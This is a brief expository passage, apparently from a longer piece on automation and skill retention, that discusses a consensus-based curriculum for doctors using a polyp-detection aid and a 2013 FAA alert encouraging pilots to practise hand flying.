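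The curriculum is based on agreement among experts, not on a trial of the curriculum. Its emphasis on basic competence is reasonable, but in the small study of new doctors described earlier, those who trained with the polyp aid did better when working without it than those who trained unaided. Monitoring would detect a loss of unaided skill only if hospitals separately recorded results from days without the aid.

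In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Flying by hand gives pilots practice at controlling the aircraft, but not necessarily at the mental tasks that pilots had more trouble with in the simulator study described earlier.
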